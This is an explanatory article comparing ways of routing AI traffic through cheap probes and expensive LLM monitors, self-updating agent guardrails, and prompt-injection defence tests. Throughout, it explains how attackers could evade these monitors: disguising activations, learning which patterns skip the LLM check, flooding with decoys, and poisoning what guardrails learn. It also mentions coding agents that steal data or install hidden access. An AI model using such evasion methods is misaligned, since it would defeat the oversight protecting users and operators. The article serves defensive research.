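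Shah and colleagues also prove that the budgets matter more than the policy, assuming that the regular staff work at a constant rate. If the attacker has at least 4,800 more alerts than the defender has extra inspections, no policy can reliably keep the wait much below four hours. If the attacker has no advantage, a simple rule that adds just enough inspections to bring the backlog back down whenever it passes a set threshold gives reasonable protection. In simulations with a two-hour threshold, the worst wait rose to between three and four hours under this rule and between two and three under the learned policy.

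The learned policy had a weakness that the simple rule largely avoided. An extra analyst has to work for at least 15 minutes, enough for 60 inspections, and the designers had assumed that attackers would also send alerts in multiples of 60. Shah and colleagues let the attacker send multiples of 30 instead. The policy then used disproportionately many extra inspections on small batches of alerts until it had none left, and the centre spent 12% of hours in the red zone.

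The researchers added this attack to the training data and retrained the policy, in effect running one more round of the double-oracle method. The new policy allowed a slightly larger backlog before reacting. It kept the wait below two hours 95% of the time, and further searches found no other harmful attack, even with batches as small as one alert. However, the fix came only after someone had questioned the assumption about batch sizes, because training against the best attacker in the original simulator would never have revealed the problem.

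### What the defender needs to know in advance

The method by Tong and colleagues requires a list of possible attacks and the alerts that each one raises. They built this list by running recorded attacks through Suricata. A service could do the same with known jailbreaks, but training on that list would not reward a policy for investigating alerts that only a new attack would trigger. For example, the simple plan with 600, 370 and 30 investigations ignores four of the seven alert types. A new attack that raised only those four types would always succeed against this plan, whereas the even split would have some chance of catching it.

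The defender also has to know how many false alerts to expect. Yan and colleagues assume that attackers won't manipulate these numbers because it isn't worth the effort. That may be true of hospital employees, but the attackers in the backlog study did manipulate them. On a public AI service, anyone with an account can send harmless requests that look suspicious. In the network example, investigating 600 "bad-unknown" alerts detects Heartbleed 85% of the time. If the attacker adds 1,600 decoys of that type, the same number of investigations detects it only 56% of the time. Tong and colleagues' policy can respond to the higher count, but only by investigating fewer alerts of other types. They tested the policy with wrong guesses about the attacker's budget and left errors in the other inputs to future work.

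Finally, the training has to take place in a simulator. Each best response took 500 simulated games of 400 periods, or 200,000 periods. At 30 minutes per period, that would take more than 11 years on a real network. The learner also receives a penalty for every attack it misses, and only in a simulator are all the missed attacks known.

More recent systems also train in advance. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains an alert-ranking policy on stored data, and *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) still combines reinforcement learning with a double oracle. Ndichu and colleagues warn that the mix of alerts changes over time, so trained models gradually become outdated. They also found that studies of alert filters in real use rarely report any defence against attackers who try to fool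 the filter.

*Online Double Oracle* (2021) combines the double-oracle method with online learning. The standard method prepares for the strongest opponent, so it can't take advantage of one who plays badly or keeps changing strategy. The online version keeps the growing set of policies but learns during play which of them to use. A guardrail service could similarly train several good policies in a simulator and use live results only to decide how often to use each one. It would then need to learn far less from its few confirmed detections.

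## Deciding which LLM traffic gets the expensive monitor

An AI service can have another LLM read a conversation before human reviewers do. Monitoring every request with a capable LLM could nearly double the service's computing costs, so AI companies run a much cheaper check first.

The check that uses less compute is often a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Since the model computes these anyway, a probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

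### Predicting whether the expensive model would help

One simple rule is to send the LLM whichever requests the probe is least sure about. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that this rule ignores how well the LLM would do on those requests. The call is wasted if the LLM would be just as unsure, and it does harm if the LLM would be wrong.

They measure the benefit of a call by its delegation value:

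v = P_expert(*y*) − P_probe(*y*)

Here *y* is the correct answer, and P is the probability that the expert or the probe assigns to it. The value is positive if replacing the probe's verdict with the expert's would bring the result closer to the correct answer. The first two rows below are cases from the paper, and the third is made up. The task is to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those that could lead to serious harm.

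| Input | Correct answer | Probe's probability of high stakes | Expert's probability of high stakes | Delegation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist scan report | Low stakes | 5% | About 100% | −0.95 |
| Advice on damaging someone's car | High stakes | About 0% | About 100% | +1.00 |
| Ambiguous request | High stakes | 50% | 50% | 0 |

With a budget to send 20% of inputs to the expert, the uncertainty rule sent the wrist scan, which the probe had judged correctly, but did not send the car question, which the probe had misjudged with high confidence.

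The service doesn't have the correct answer when a request arrives, so it can't calculate the delegation value. Pona and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict it. They run the first probe and the expert on 1,380 labelled examples, calculate the delegation value for each one, and train the second probe on the same activations that the first one uses. Its predictions are rough, with a rank correlation with the true values of 0.33 for a strong expert and 0.57 for a weak one, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

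### Calibrating a threshold to a budget

The service calls the expert whenever the predicted value exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold means more calls, so Pona and colleagues choose it using a separate set of calibration data:

1. Estimate the call rate and accuracy for up to 100 possible thresholds, and drop any threshold that another one beats on both.
2. Test the remaining thresholds on new data, starting with the one that makes the fewest calls. For each, a statistical test asks whether the true call rate could still be over budget.
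3. Stop at the first threshold that fails the test.
4. Among those that passed, pick the one with the best estimated performance.

In the experiments, the second step had about 555 examples. With a 30% budget and a 10% risk of error, a threshold passes only if it sends at most about 152 of them (27.4%) to the expert. The limit is below 30% because a threshold that exceeds the budget overall could, by chance, stay within it on the sample.

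The procedure is therefore guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of picking a threshold whose true call rate is over budget. Pona and colleagues checked this by splitting their data at random 500 times. The call rate went over budget in 3.0% of trials with the strong expert and 4.0% with the weak one. Without the first step, the figures were 8.6% and 6.6%.

The method can also guarantee a minimum accuracy and then make as few calls as possible. With a target of 80% and the strong expert, accuracy fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when the researchers accepted any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration data. The guarantee required calling the expert on 45% of inputs instead of 21%, and in a third of trials no threshold passed the test.

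### Gains with strong and weak experts

The four test datasets contain conversations with an AI assistant (Anthropic HH), clinical notes (MTSamples), doctor-patient conversations (MTS-Dialog) and exchanges in which an AI system uses software tools (ToolACE). The strong expert model had 27 billion parameters. The weak one had 1 billion and often did worse than the probe.

One of the two performance measures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The probe alone had an AUROC of about 85% and an accuracy of about 73%.

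The table shows how much better the method did than the uncertainty rule when both could send up to 35% of inputs to the expert.

| Expert | Gain in AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Weak | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |

With the weak expert, the method also stopped calling the expert when further calls didn't help. Given a budget of 80%, it used only about 35%, whereas the uncertainty rule always uses its full budget. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the uncertainty rule averaged the two scores while the new method replaced the probe's score with the expert's. The new method kept its advantage at low and moderate budgets when both handled the scores the same way.

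An expensive monitor can easily be less accurate than a cheaper one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters, trained on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in a test set, while a monitor based on the LLM Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. Running the probe on an additional graphics processor reduced the main model's output speed by 0.6%. Replacing this probe's verdicts with the LLM's would often make them worse.

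### What the guarantee leaves out when attackers adapt

The statistical test treats the calibration data and future requests as random draws from the same source. If the mix of requests changes, the call rate can change too, even without attackers. The table shows how often the method called the strong expert on each dataset when its budget was 20%.

| Dataset | Share sent to the expert |
|---|---|
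| Anthropic HH | 31.8% |
| MTS-Dialog | 31.5% |
| MTSamples | 8.0% |
| ToolACE | 7.5% |

Together, these make up about 17% of inputs, which is within the budget. If all the traffic resembled Anthropic HH, the same threshold would send about 32% to the expert. Attackers could deliberately push the service over budget by sending many requests that score above the threshold. If a service normally sends 30% of its traffic to the expert, attackers who supplied a tenth of all traffic could raise that share to 37%.

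A service can detect this just by counting its calls. Attacks are harder to notice when the probe scores them as safe and the second probe doesn't send them to the expert. Both probes read the same activations, so an attack that makes its activations look harmless could get past both. Pona and colleagues mention earlier research in which attackers got past probes this way, but didn't test such attacks on their own system.

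If one request in 1,000 is an attack, missing every attack lowers overall accuracy and the call rate by at most 0.1 percentage points each. The guarantees on budget and overall accuracy could therefore both still hold in practice while every attack got through. The budget guarantee does not cover detection, and the accuracy guarantee depends almost entirely on harmless requests. Guaranteeing a detection rate for attacks would require calibration data that resembled the attackers' next attempts.

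Retraining the second probe on live traffic would bring back the starvation problem from the policing model, because the service gets the expert's verdict only on requests it sends to the expert. The service would need an exploration floor and someone to label the results.

### Learning from the small model's mistakes

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler training target for a similar problem. It pairs a 1-billion-parameter safety classifier with an 8-billion-parameter one. A training example gets the label 1 if the small model is wrong and the large one is right, and 0 otherwise. In one example, a user asks how to hide a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small model classifies the exchange as harmful and the large one correctly classifies it as safe, so the label is 1. If both models are wrong, the label is 0, because running the large model wouldn't help.

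A perfect router would need the large model very rarely. The table shows F1 scores on a public test set. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful examples caught.

| Method | F1 score | Examples sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0.67 | 0% |
| Large model only | 0.71 | 100% |
| Perfect routing | 0.81 | 5.1% |

The perfect router beats the large model because it uses the small model for the cases that only the small model gets right. The trained router falls well short of the perfect one. Lee and colleagues' router averaged an F1 of 0.50 across six datasets at picking out the examples labelled 1, compared with 0.35 for a rule based on the small model's uncertainty. The uncertainty rule did better on one of the six, the OpenAI dataset (0.42 compared with 0.35).

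They also prove that the router's expected loss exceeds that of perfect routing by at most M√P, where P is the probability of a routing mistake and M measures how much the two models' losses typically differ. The router must make a quarter as many mistakes to halve this limit. Attackers can raise P by finding requests that the router handles badly, and the training does nothing to prevent this.

Pona and colleagues compared a yes-or-no target like SafeRoute's with their own, which also records how much the expert would help. With the weak expert and a 50% budget, their target raised AUROC by 2.6 points and accuracy by 3.8 points over the yes-or-no target. The differences were smaller with the strong expert.

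### What a cheaper cascade gives up

Cost savings can look impressive if a report leaves out the extra errors. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents, some of which went off task to steal data or install hidden access. Its cascade first compares each step with 847 text patterns and asks an LLM only if the patterns don't give a confident answer either way. The patterns settled 74.2% of steps, which cut the cost per 1,000 steps from $0.30 to $0.077.

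| Result on 216 new agent runs | LLM on every step | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged | 95.4% | 75.9% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 5.6% | 44.4% |
| Flags on harmful runs raised within three steps of the first harmful one | 89% | 40% |

The average run had 12.7 steps, so on 100 harmless runs the cascade would save about 28 cents and raise about 39 more false alarms. Reviewing those alarms would cost far more than 28 cents, even if a person spent only a minute on each. The size of this effect is uncertain, because on a larger set that shared its templates with the development data, the cascade flagged fewer harmless runs than the LLM (26% versus 36%). The LLM still raised its flags at the right time more often on that set.

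Felicia and colleagues found that the savings hardly changed when the share of harmful runs rose from 1% to 20%. But they varied only the number of harmful runs, not their content. An attacker who learned which patterns lead to a confident "harmless" verdict could avoid the LLM altogether, which would also lower the service's bill.

A more expensive model isn't always better either. In the same study, Claude Opus 4 cost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini but caught slightly fewer harmful runs (93% compared with 95%), with the same false alarm rate.

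### Measuring detection against cost

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compare monitors by the share of harmful conversations they flag when they may flag at most 10% of harmless ones. They then set this against the cost per conversation:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written per sample

The number of tokens a monitor reads depends heavily on how much of the conversation it rereads. In a conversation of 20 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 10,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation so far at every message processes 105,000.

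Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 artificial conversations with AI agents. In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, an instruction hidden in a tool's output hijacks the agent. The benchmark also records whether the monitor's first flag comes in time, meaning after the agent commits to something harmful but no later than the action that completes the goal. These results are for one model, Gemma 4, with three different instructions:

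| What the monitor does | Split tasks caught | Caught in time | Hijacked agents caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's latest message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the overall intent | 96% | 17% | Cannot meet the 10% limit | – |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |

Reading the whole conversation was worth the extra tokens only if the instructions asked the right question. The monitor that judged intent ran at every message, so it cost more than the one that judged actions, which ran only when the agent spoke. Yet it was almost useless against hijacked agents. (The timing figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to score the monitors.)

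The model size a monitor needs also depends on the attack. When attackers split up a task, monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUROC of at least 90% with a model of only 2 billion parameters. When attackers hijacked an agent, the AUROC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 98% with 27 billion parameters to 81% with 2 billion. If attackers switched from splitting tasks to hijacking agents, a service that chose the smaller model to save money would lose much of its protection.

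### How AI companies do it

The final version of the Anthropic defence uses a probe to screen every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it. Cunningham and colleagues tested this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and the probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier. The table compares the system with Anthropic's earlier ones and shows how much computation each uses relative to the oldest.

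| System | Computing cost | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The 3.5% is a share of the computing the old classifiers used, not of the company's total. The weakness rate in the last row is based on one weakness in about 198,000 attempts, so that system may not be safer than the two above it. But the testers were people who could try new attacks over an estimated 1,736 hours in total, so the results are better evidence about adaptive attackers than any fixed test set.

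Part of the improvement came from combining two different kinds of check. On stored jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

Google DeepMind has a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and call an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only for scores in between. One version had a lower test loss than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Another called Flash on 8% of inputs and had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Probes trained only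 on short prompts did badly on long ones, but a new probe design largely fixed this.

The findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Alfano and colleagues estimate that their probe cut that rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But they replayed attacks that people had developed against the underlying model, so those attackers had no chance to respond to the probe.

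OpenAI changes how much computing power it uses for monitoring over time. It often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of computing power for safety reasoning (up to 16% of the total), then adjusts the policies as staff learn more about the risks. The reasoning model reads the current policy with each request, so staff can change the policy faster than they could retrain a classifier. Sometimes the review runs while the user is already receiving an answer, and the service can still step in if the review finds a problem. OpenAI's account doesn't include refusal rates.

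None of the three companies describes routing that learns automatically from live detections. Anthropic trained its probe on prepared examples, Google chose its thresholds on validation data and OpenAI relies on staff to revise its policies. This makes the routing slower to respond to new attacks, but it also means that attackers can't steer it by sending decoys. (Some experimental guardrails do update themselves by rewriting their own checks.)

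### How a small audit budget delays discovery

Any routing rule can stop working, and detecting this usually requires people to check a sample of requests. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) studies how long it takes to discover that a model's error rate has risen when only a small share of its outputs can be checked.

Suppose the auditor chooses what to check using only the results of earlier checks. Cao proves that for small budgets and strict limits on false alarms, the worst-case delay is at least about

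ln A / h + 1/*b*

where *b* is the share of requests the auditor can check before the change. A higher A means fewer false alarms, since the chance of one within *m* requests is at most *m*/A. The number *h* measures how far the new error rate is above the acceptable limit, and is small when the two are close. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence, and the second is the wait for the next check. At 1%, that wait is 100 requests, and at 0.2% it is 500.

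Delays are much longer in practice, because the auditor needs many checks to tell a real change from random variation. Cao simulated this with a model that predicts people's incomes from US census data. One auditor used only past results. Another also monitored the inputs, which requires no labels, and began checking every request when the inputs looked unusual. The table shows the average number of requests before the alarm.

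| Share checked before the change | Past results only, inputs look the same | Watching inputs, inputs change | Watching inputs, inputs look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,906 | 1,063–2,030 | 136,060 |
| 0.5% | 8,417 | 1,131–2,118 | 171,413 |
| 0.2% | 18,957 | 1,245–2,230 | 193,622 |

The simulations ended after 200,000 requests, so the true averages in the last column would be higher. Combining the two methods avoided the worst failures. With a 1% budget, the combination took 9,614 requests when the inputs looked the same, and when they changed, it was about as fast as watching the inputs.

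Attackers would prefer the slow cases, so they have a reason to make their attacks look like ordinary requests. They could also swamp the reviewers with strange but harmless requests, because the auditor flags unusual inputs and the budget applies only to normal traffic. When Cao switched from Californian data to data from Washington, DC, the auditor that monitored inputs flagged more than 99.7% of cases for checking, even though the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%.

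Guardrails face longer delays than these because missed attacks are rare. Suppose a service accepts that 0.1% of the requests it allows are attacks, and the true share rises to 0.2%. With A set to one million, Cao's formula gives about 36,000 checked requests to detect the rise. If reviewers check a random 1% of allowed requests, the service will allow about 3.6 million requests before then, including about 7,000 attacks. For known kinds of attack, planted tests could reveal a drop in detection sooner.

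## LLM guardrails that learn their own checks

The systems in the previous sections choose among checks that engineers wrote or trained in advance. Some newer guardrails for AI agents write their own checks and revise them while the agent works. Engineers then don't have to predict every risk, but the guardrail may drop a check that is needed later.

### How AGrail adds and drops checks

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, present a guardrail that examines each action an agent is about to take. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a file, and the destination folder already has a file with the same name. The command looks harmless but would destroy the older file, so the useful check is whether the destination is free. AGrail keeps such checks in a memory, sorted by type of action, and updates them each time a similar action comes up:

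1. A small model rewrites the action in general terms, so that moving any file leads to the same entry in memory. AGrail retrieves the checks stored there.
2. An LLM called the Analyzer compares these checks with the risks it identifies in the action. It can add missing checks, merge or reword overlapping ones, or write a new list if the stored one doesn't fit.
3. A second copy of the same LLM, the Executor, goes through the list. It deletes checks that it considers wrong, redundant, unnecessary or likely to block legitimate actions. It applies the others by reasoning or by running a tool, such as a program that looks up which files exist.
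4. If any check fails, AGrail blocks the action. Whatever the result, the Executor's list replaces the old one in memory.

These changes depend only on the judgement of the two LLMs. AGrail gets no feedback on whether an action it allowed caused harm or whether one it blocked was safe. Unlike a bandit algorithm, which keeps checks that have caught attacks, AGrail keeps the checks that an LLM still judges necessary.

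### What the memory contributes

The table compares three guardrails for an agent that operates a Linux computer: AGrail running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one fixed prompt, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

| | AGrail | Fixed prompt | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions allowed | 95.6% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Sabotage attempts that succeeded | 3.8% | 0% | 55.2% |
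| Prompt injections that succeeded | 0% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Actions harmful only in context that got through | 5% | 20% | 100% |

Each kind of attack had between 20 and 30 cases, so the 5% is a single case. AGrail could also use tools to inspect the computer, so its lead doesn't come from the memory alone.

In another test, Luo and colleagues varied only AGrail's memory. A web agent had to follow rules such as not renting a car to someone without a driving licence.

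| Memory (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Accuracy | Share of flags that were correct | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Learned beforehand, then frozen | 96.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Still learning during the test | 99.1% | 100% | 98.2% |

Learning during the test removed the false alarms, but AGrail then missed a few violations. This is consistent with the Executor deleting some checks that were too strict and occasionally a useful one. The drop in detection is within the variation between runs, so it could be chance.

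When Luo and colleagues shuffled the order of the tasks, accuracy varied between runs by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, and by about 1 point with Claude.

AGrail also needs time to learn. In a test with 80 prompt injections against web agents, the GPT-4o version let seven through, all among the first 30. The attacks came from a fixed set, so they didn't adapt as AGrail learned to stop them.

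### Can a rarely needed check disappear?

AGrail changes an entry only when a similar action comes up, so a check for a rare type of action is fairly safe from removal. A check that seldom matters is at greater risk if it belongs to a common action. For example, most file moves overwrite nothing, and each time the Executor could remove the check on the destination as unnecessary.

Suppose the Executor has a 1% chance of deleting the check on each file move. If nothing restores it, the check has a 37% chance of surviving 100 file moves and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If the Analyzer adds it back 5% of the time when it is missing, the check will be present for 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%, of file moves in the long run. These probabilities are invented, and the Analyzer may be more likely to restore the check when an action is visibly dangerous. But then AGrail is relying on the LLM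 to spot the danger anew each time, which it could do without a memory.

Luo and colleagues showed that deletion works quickly. They filled the memory with irrelevant and redundant checks, then presented the same action repeatedly. After about four repetitions, the memory had settled close to the correct list. Every repetition required the same checks, so the experiment did not test how deletion affects a check needed once in 500 actions.

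So far, there is more evidence of AGrail blocking too much than too little. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which proposes a rival method, examined AGrail's mistakes on agents that type commands into a computer and found that most were false alarms. AGrail sometimes blocked a step because the overall task was malicious, even though the agent was refusing to do the task.

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, use evidence from outside the model. Users report wrong decisions, and an LLM turns the reports into general rules. For each rule, LiSA counts the cases that support it (*s*) and those that contradict it. It applies the rule only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy exceeds a threshold. With no contradictions, the estimate is

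δ^(1/(*s* + 1))

where a smaller δ means more caution. If δ is 0.1, one supporting case gives an estimate of 32% and six give 72%. With a threshold of 70%, LiSA would therefore ignore a rule until it had six supporting cases. A rule that LiSA isn't using can't gain support from everyday operation, which is a form of starvation. It has to wait for more user reports, and attackers won't report their own successes.

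### How Self-Evolving Defense learns from successful attacks

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, SED, that learns from successful attacks. When an agent finishes a task, an LLM judge reads the full record and decides whether the agent did something harmful. The judge is the same model as the agent and isn't told which tasks are attacks. If it finds harm, another LLM call writes up to three policies that could have prevented it. Each policy describes when it applies, what to look for and how to respond. SED later adds the most relevant policies to the agent's instructions.

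SED organises its policies as a tree, with general rules above specific ones. It merges a new policy into an existing one if they overlap, but it has no step that deletes old policies. A rarely needed policy therefore stays in memory, although it may go unused. For each request, SED selects at most three policies, with no more than two from the same branch, plus the general rules above them. It revises a policy only after using it at least five times.

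A few policies can account for most uses. By the time the researchers examined its memory on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, SED had written 12 policies from 17 successful attacks and had used one of those policies 303 times.

Le and colleagues tested SED with two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revise their requests after seeing the agent's answers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. "Best static defence" is the lowest attack success rate among four defences that don't learn during the test.

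| Agent's model | Attacker | No defence | Best static defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

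SED did best in every row, but its lead was large only when the model itself was easy to attack. For Kimi K3, it beat the best static defence by less than 4 percentage points.

These comparisons mix the effect of learning with other differences between the defences. A better test froze SED's memory after X-Teaming had worked through 100 harmful goals, then continued the attacks. Over the whole test, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% when SED kept learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from what SED learned early on, but continued learning cut successful attacks by almost a third compared with the frozen version.

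Successful attacks also took more attempts against SED. In a run with 100 goals, AutoDAN-Turbo achieved 98 against the undefended DeepSeek model, typically after three attempts, and ten against SED, typically after 11 or 12. Several of the ten successes came at the beginning, when the memory was still empty.

### Did the attackers adapt to the updates?

The attackers adapted to SED's answers but had no strategy for exploiting its updates. They couldn't see the policies and had a limited number of attempts at each goal. SED updates its memory only after the judge has assessed a finished attempt. AutoDAN-Turbo stopped pursuing a goal once it succeeded, so it never retried that goal to look for a way around the policy its success had produced. Later goals did expose it to the updated defence, so this was a harder test than a fixed set of prompts.

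Le and colleagues also used existing attack programs instead of designing one for SED. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

An attacker who understood the updates could try to influence what SED learns by sending many legitimate requests that the judge mistakes for successful attacks. The judge already makes this mistake on some legitimate tasks because they include steps that look harmful in isolation, and SED then writes policies that block similar tasks. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent's average score was 66.9% without policies, 64.7% with a frozen set learned from attacks, and 63.1% when SED kept learning during the tasks.

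If the judge makes the opposite mistake and misses a successful attack, SED writes no policy and the same attack can work again. Using the same model as agent and judge makes this more likely, because a request that misleads one may also mislead the other. Le and colleagues didn't test whether a stronger judge would help.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when a guardrail updates itself, better detection today doesn't show that the examples behind the update were safe to learn from. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an independent audit to a system that writes its own guardrail tools.

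### How fast a production guardrail can change

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-updating guardrail that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used in its product since April 2026. The company's security staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. LLMs then write about 4,000 training conversations, half harmful and half harmless. The system retrains a small classifier on a selection of these, weighted towards the kind of mistake the current version makes.

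An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Human confirmation makes it harder for attackers to steer the training with decoys.

The update begins only after someone has noticed the threat. Staff look for new jailbreak techniques in customer feedback, internal tests and public sources. For new harmful topics, the system also searches for conversations unlike its training data, but it alerts staff only when it finds a group of at least 30 similar ones.

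### Tuning guardrails before deployment

A service can avoid these problems by choosing its guardrail settings in advance and keeping them fixed. Abdulkadir searched 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions, each on or off, and three filter settings. Testing all 48 on 150 prompts took 7,200 runs. An optimiser ran 24 trials on 30 prompts each, then retested the best five settings on all 150, which took 1,470 runs in total. It found settings about as good as the best from the full search, and Abdulkadir reports that it took about an eighth of the time.

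The safety scores are doubtful because the classifier that filtered the answers also judged them. By its scores, jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time with no guardrails and 90% of the time with a filter that replaced any answer rated at least 50% likely to be harmful with a refusal. If the scoring used the same 50% cut-off, nearly all of that 90% must have been refusals that the classifier still scored as harmful. It could score a refusal as harmful because its input includes the user's prompt as well as the answer.

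A better judge would make the scores more meaningful, but the search would still assume that attackers don't adapt. The results can show which settings best stop the stored prompts, but not how long those settings would keep working once attackers adapt.

### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested defenses against an attacker that keeps adapting (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, 2026). They put three secrets in a model's hidden instructions and used an LLM to try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round, then used the answers to plan the next round. The table shows when the first near-complete leak occurred, which usually revealed all three secrets.

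| Defence | First near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| None | Round 9 |
| Screening user input with rules and an LLM | Round 39 |
| Telling the model to protect the secrets | Round 49 |
| Marking user input as data | Round 84 |
| Giving the hidden instructions higher priority | Round 247 |
| Repeating the security rules before and after other instructions | Round 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | None in 500 rounds, but 23 minor leaks |
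| Output filter alone | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences combined | No leaks in 500 rounds |

Repeating the security rules allowed only one minor leak in the first 250 attacks, so ending the test there would have made this defense look almost perfect.

The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any answer containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included it. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the lower figure may be the number for each configuration.)

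This result is weaker than it looks, because the filter and the leak score both search for exact text. The filter removes almost everything that the score could count as a leak, and both would miss a secret revealed in any other form. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

The filter's one clear advantage over a learned order of checks is that it runs on every answer, so an attacker can't avoid it by waiting for the service to choose a different check. A text search like this takes so little time that a service has no reason to let a learning algorithm skip it.

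Checking every message isn't enough by itself, however. The input screening also examined every request, and it was the first defence to fail. It had to recognise malicious requests in any wording, whereas the output filter only had to find text its designers already knew. Most guardrails face the harder problem, because nobody can list every harmful answer in advance.

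## The ordering rules compared on one guardrail stack

In the two-check example, each request gets either check A or check B. A catches 90% of type X attacks, which make up 80% of attacks today, and B catches 60% of type Y attacks. A service that learns from its detections will end up running A almost every time. It could instead reserve a tenth of requests for B, or run A on 40% of requests and B on the rest, which guarantees the game value of 36% of attacks caught, whichever type attackers send.

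### Detection rates before and after a switch

Each check's contribution to the detection rate is the share of requests on which it runs, times the share of attacks it can catch, times its success rate on those attacks. The detection rate is the sum of the two contributions.

| Rule | Today's attacks | After all attackers switch to type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always run A | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0% |
| A on 90% of requests, B on 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 66% | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% |
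| A on 40% of requests, B on 60% | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 36% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |

Each 1% of requests that the service moves from A to B lowers today's detection rate by 0.6 percentage points and raises the rate after a full switch by the same amount.

### The break-even share

Some attackers may never switch. Suppose a share *p* of them moves entirely to type Y while the rest keep today's mix, and everyone sends as many attacks as before. Always running A then catches 0.72 × (1 − *p*) of all attacks. The 40% rule catches 36% whatever *p* is, so the two are equal when

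0.72 × (1 − *p*) = 0.36, so *p* = 0.5

| Share of attackers who switch | Always A | A on 90% | A on 40% | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 66% | 36% | 12% |
| 25% | 54% | 51% | 36% | 24% |
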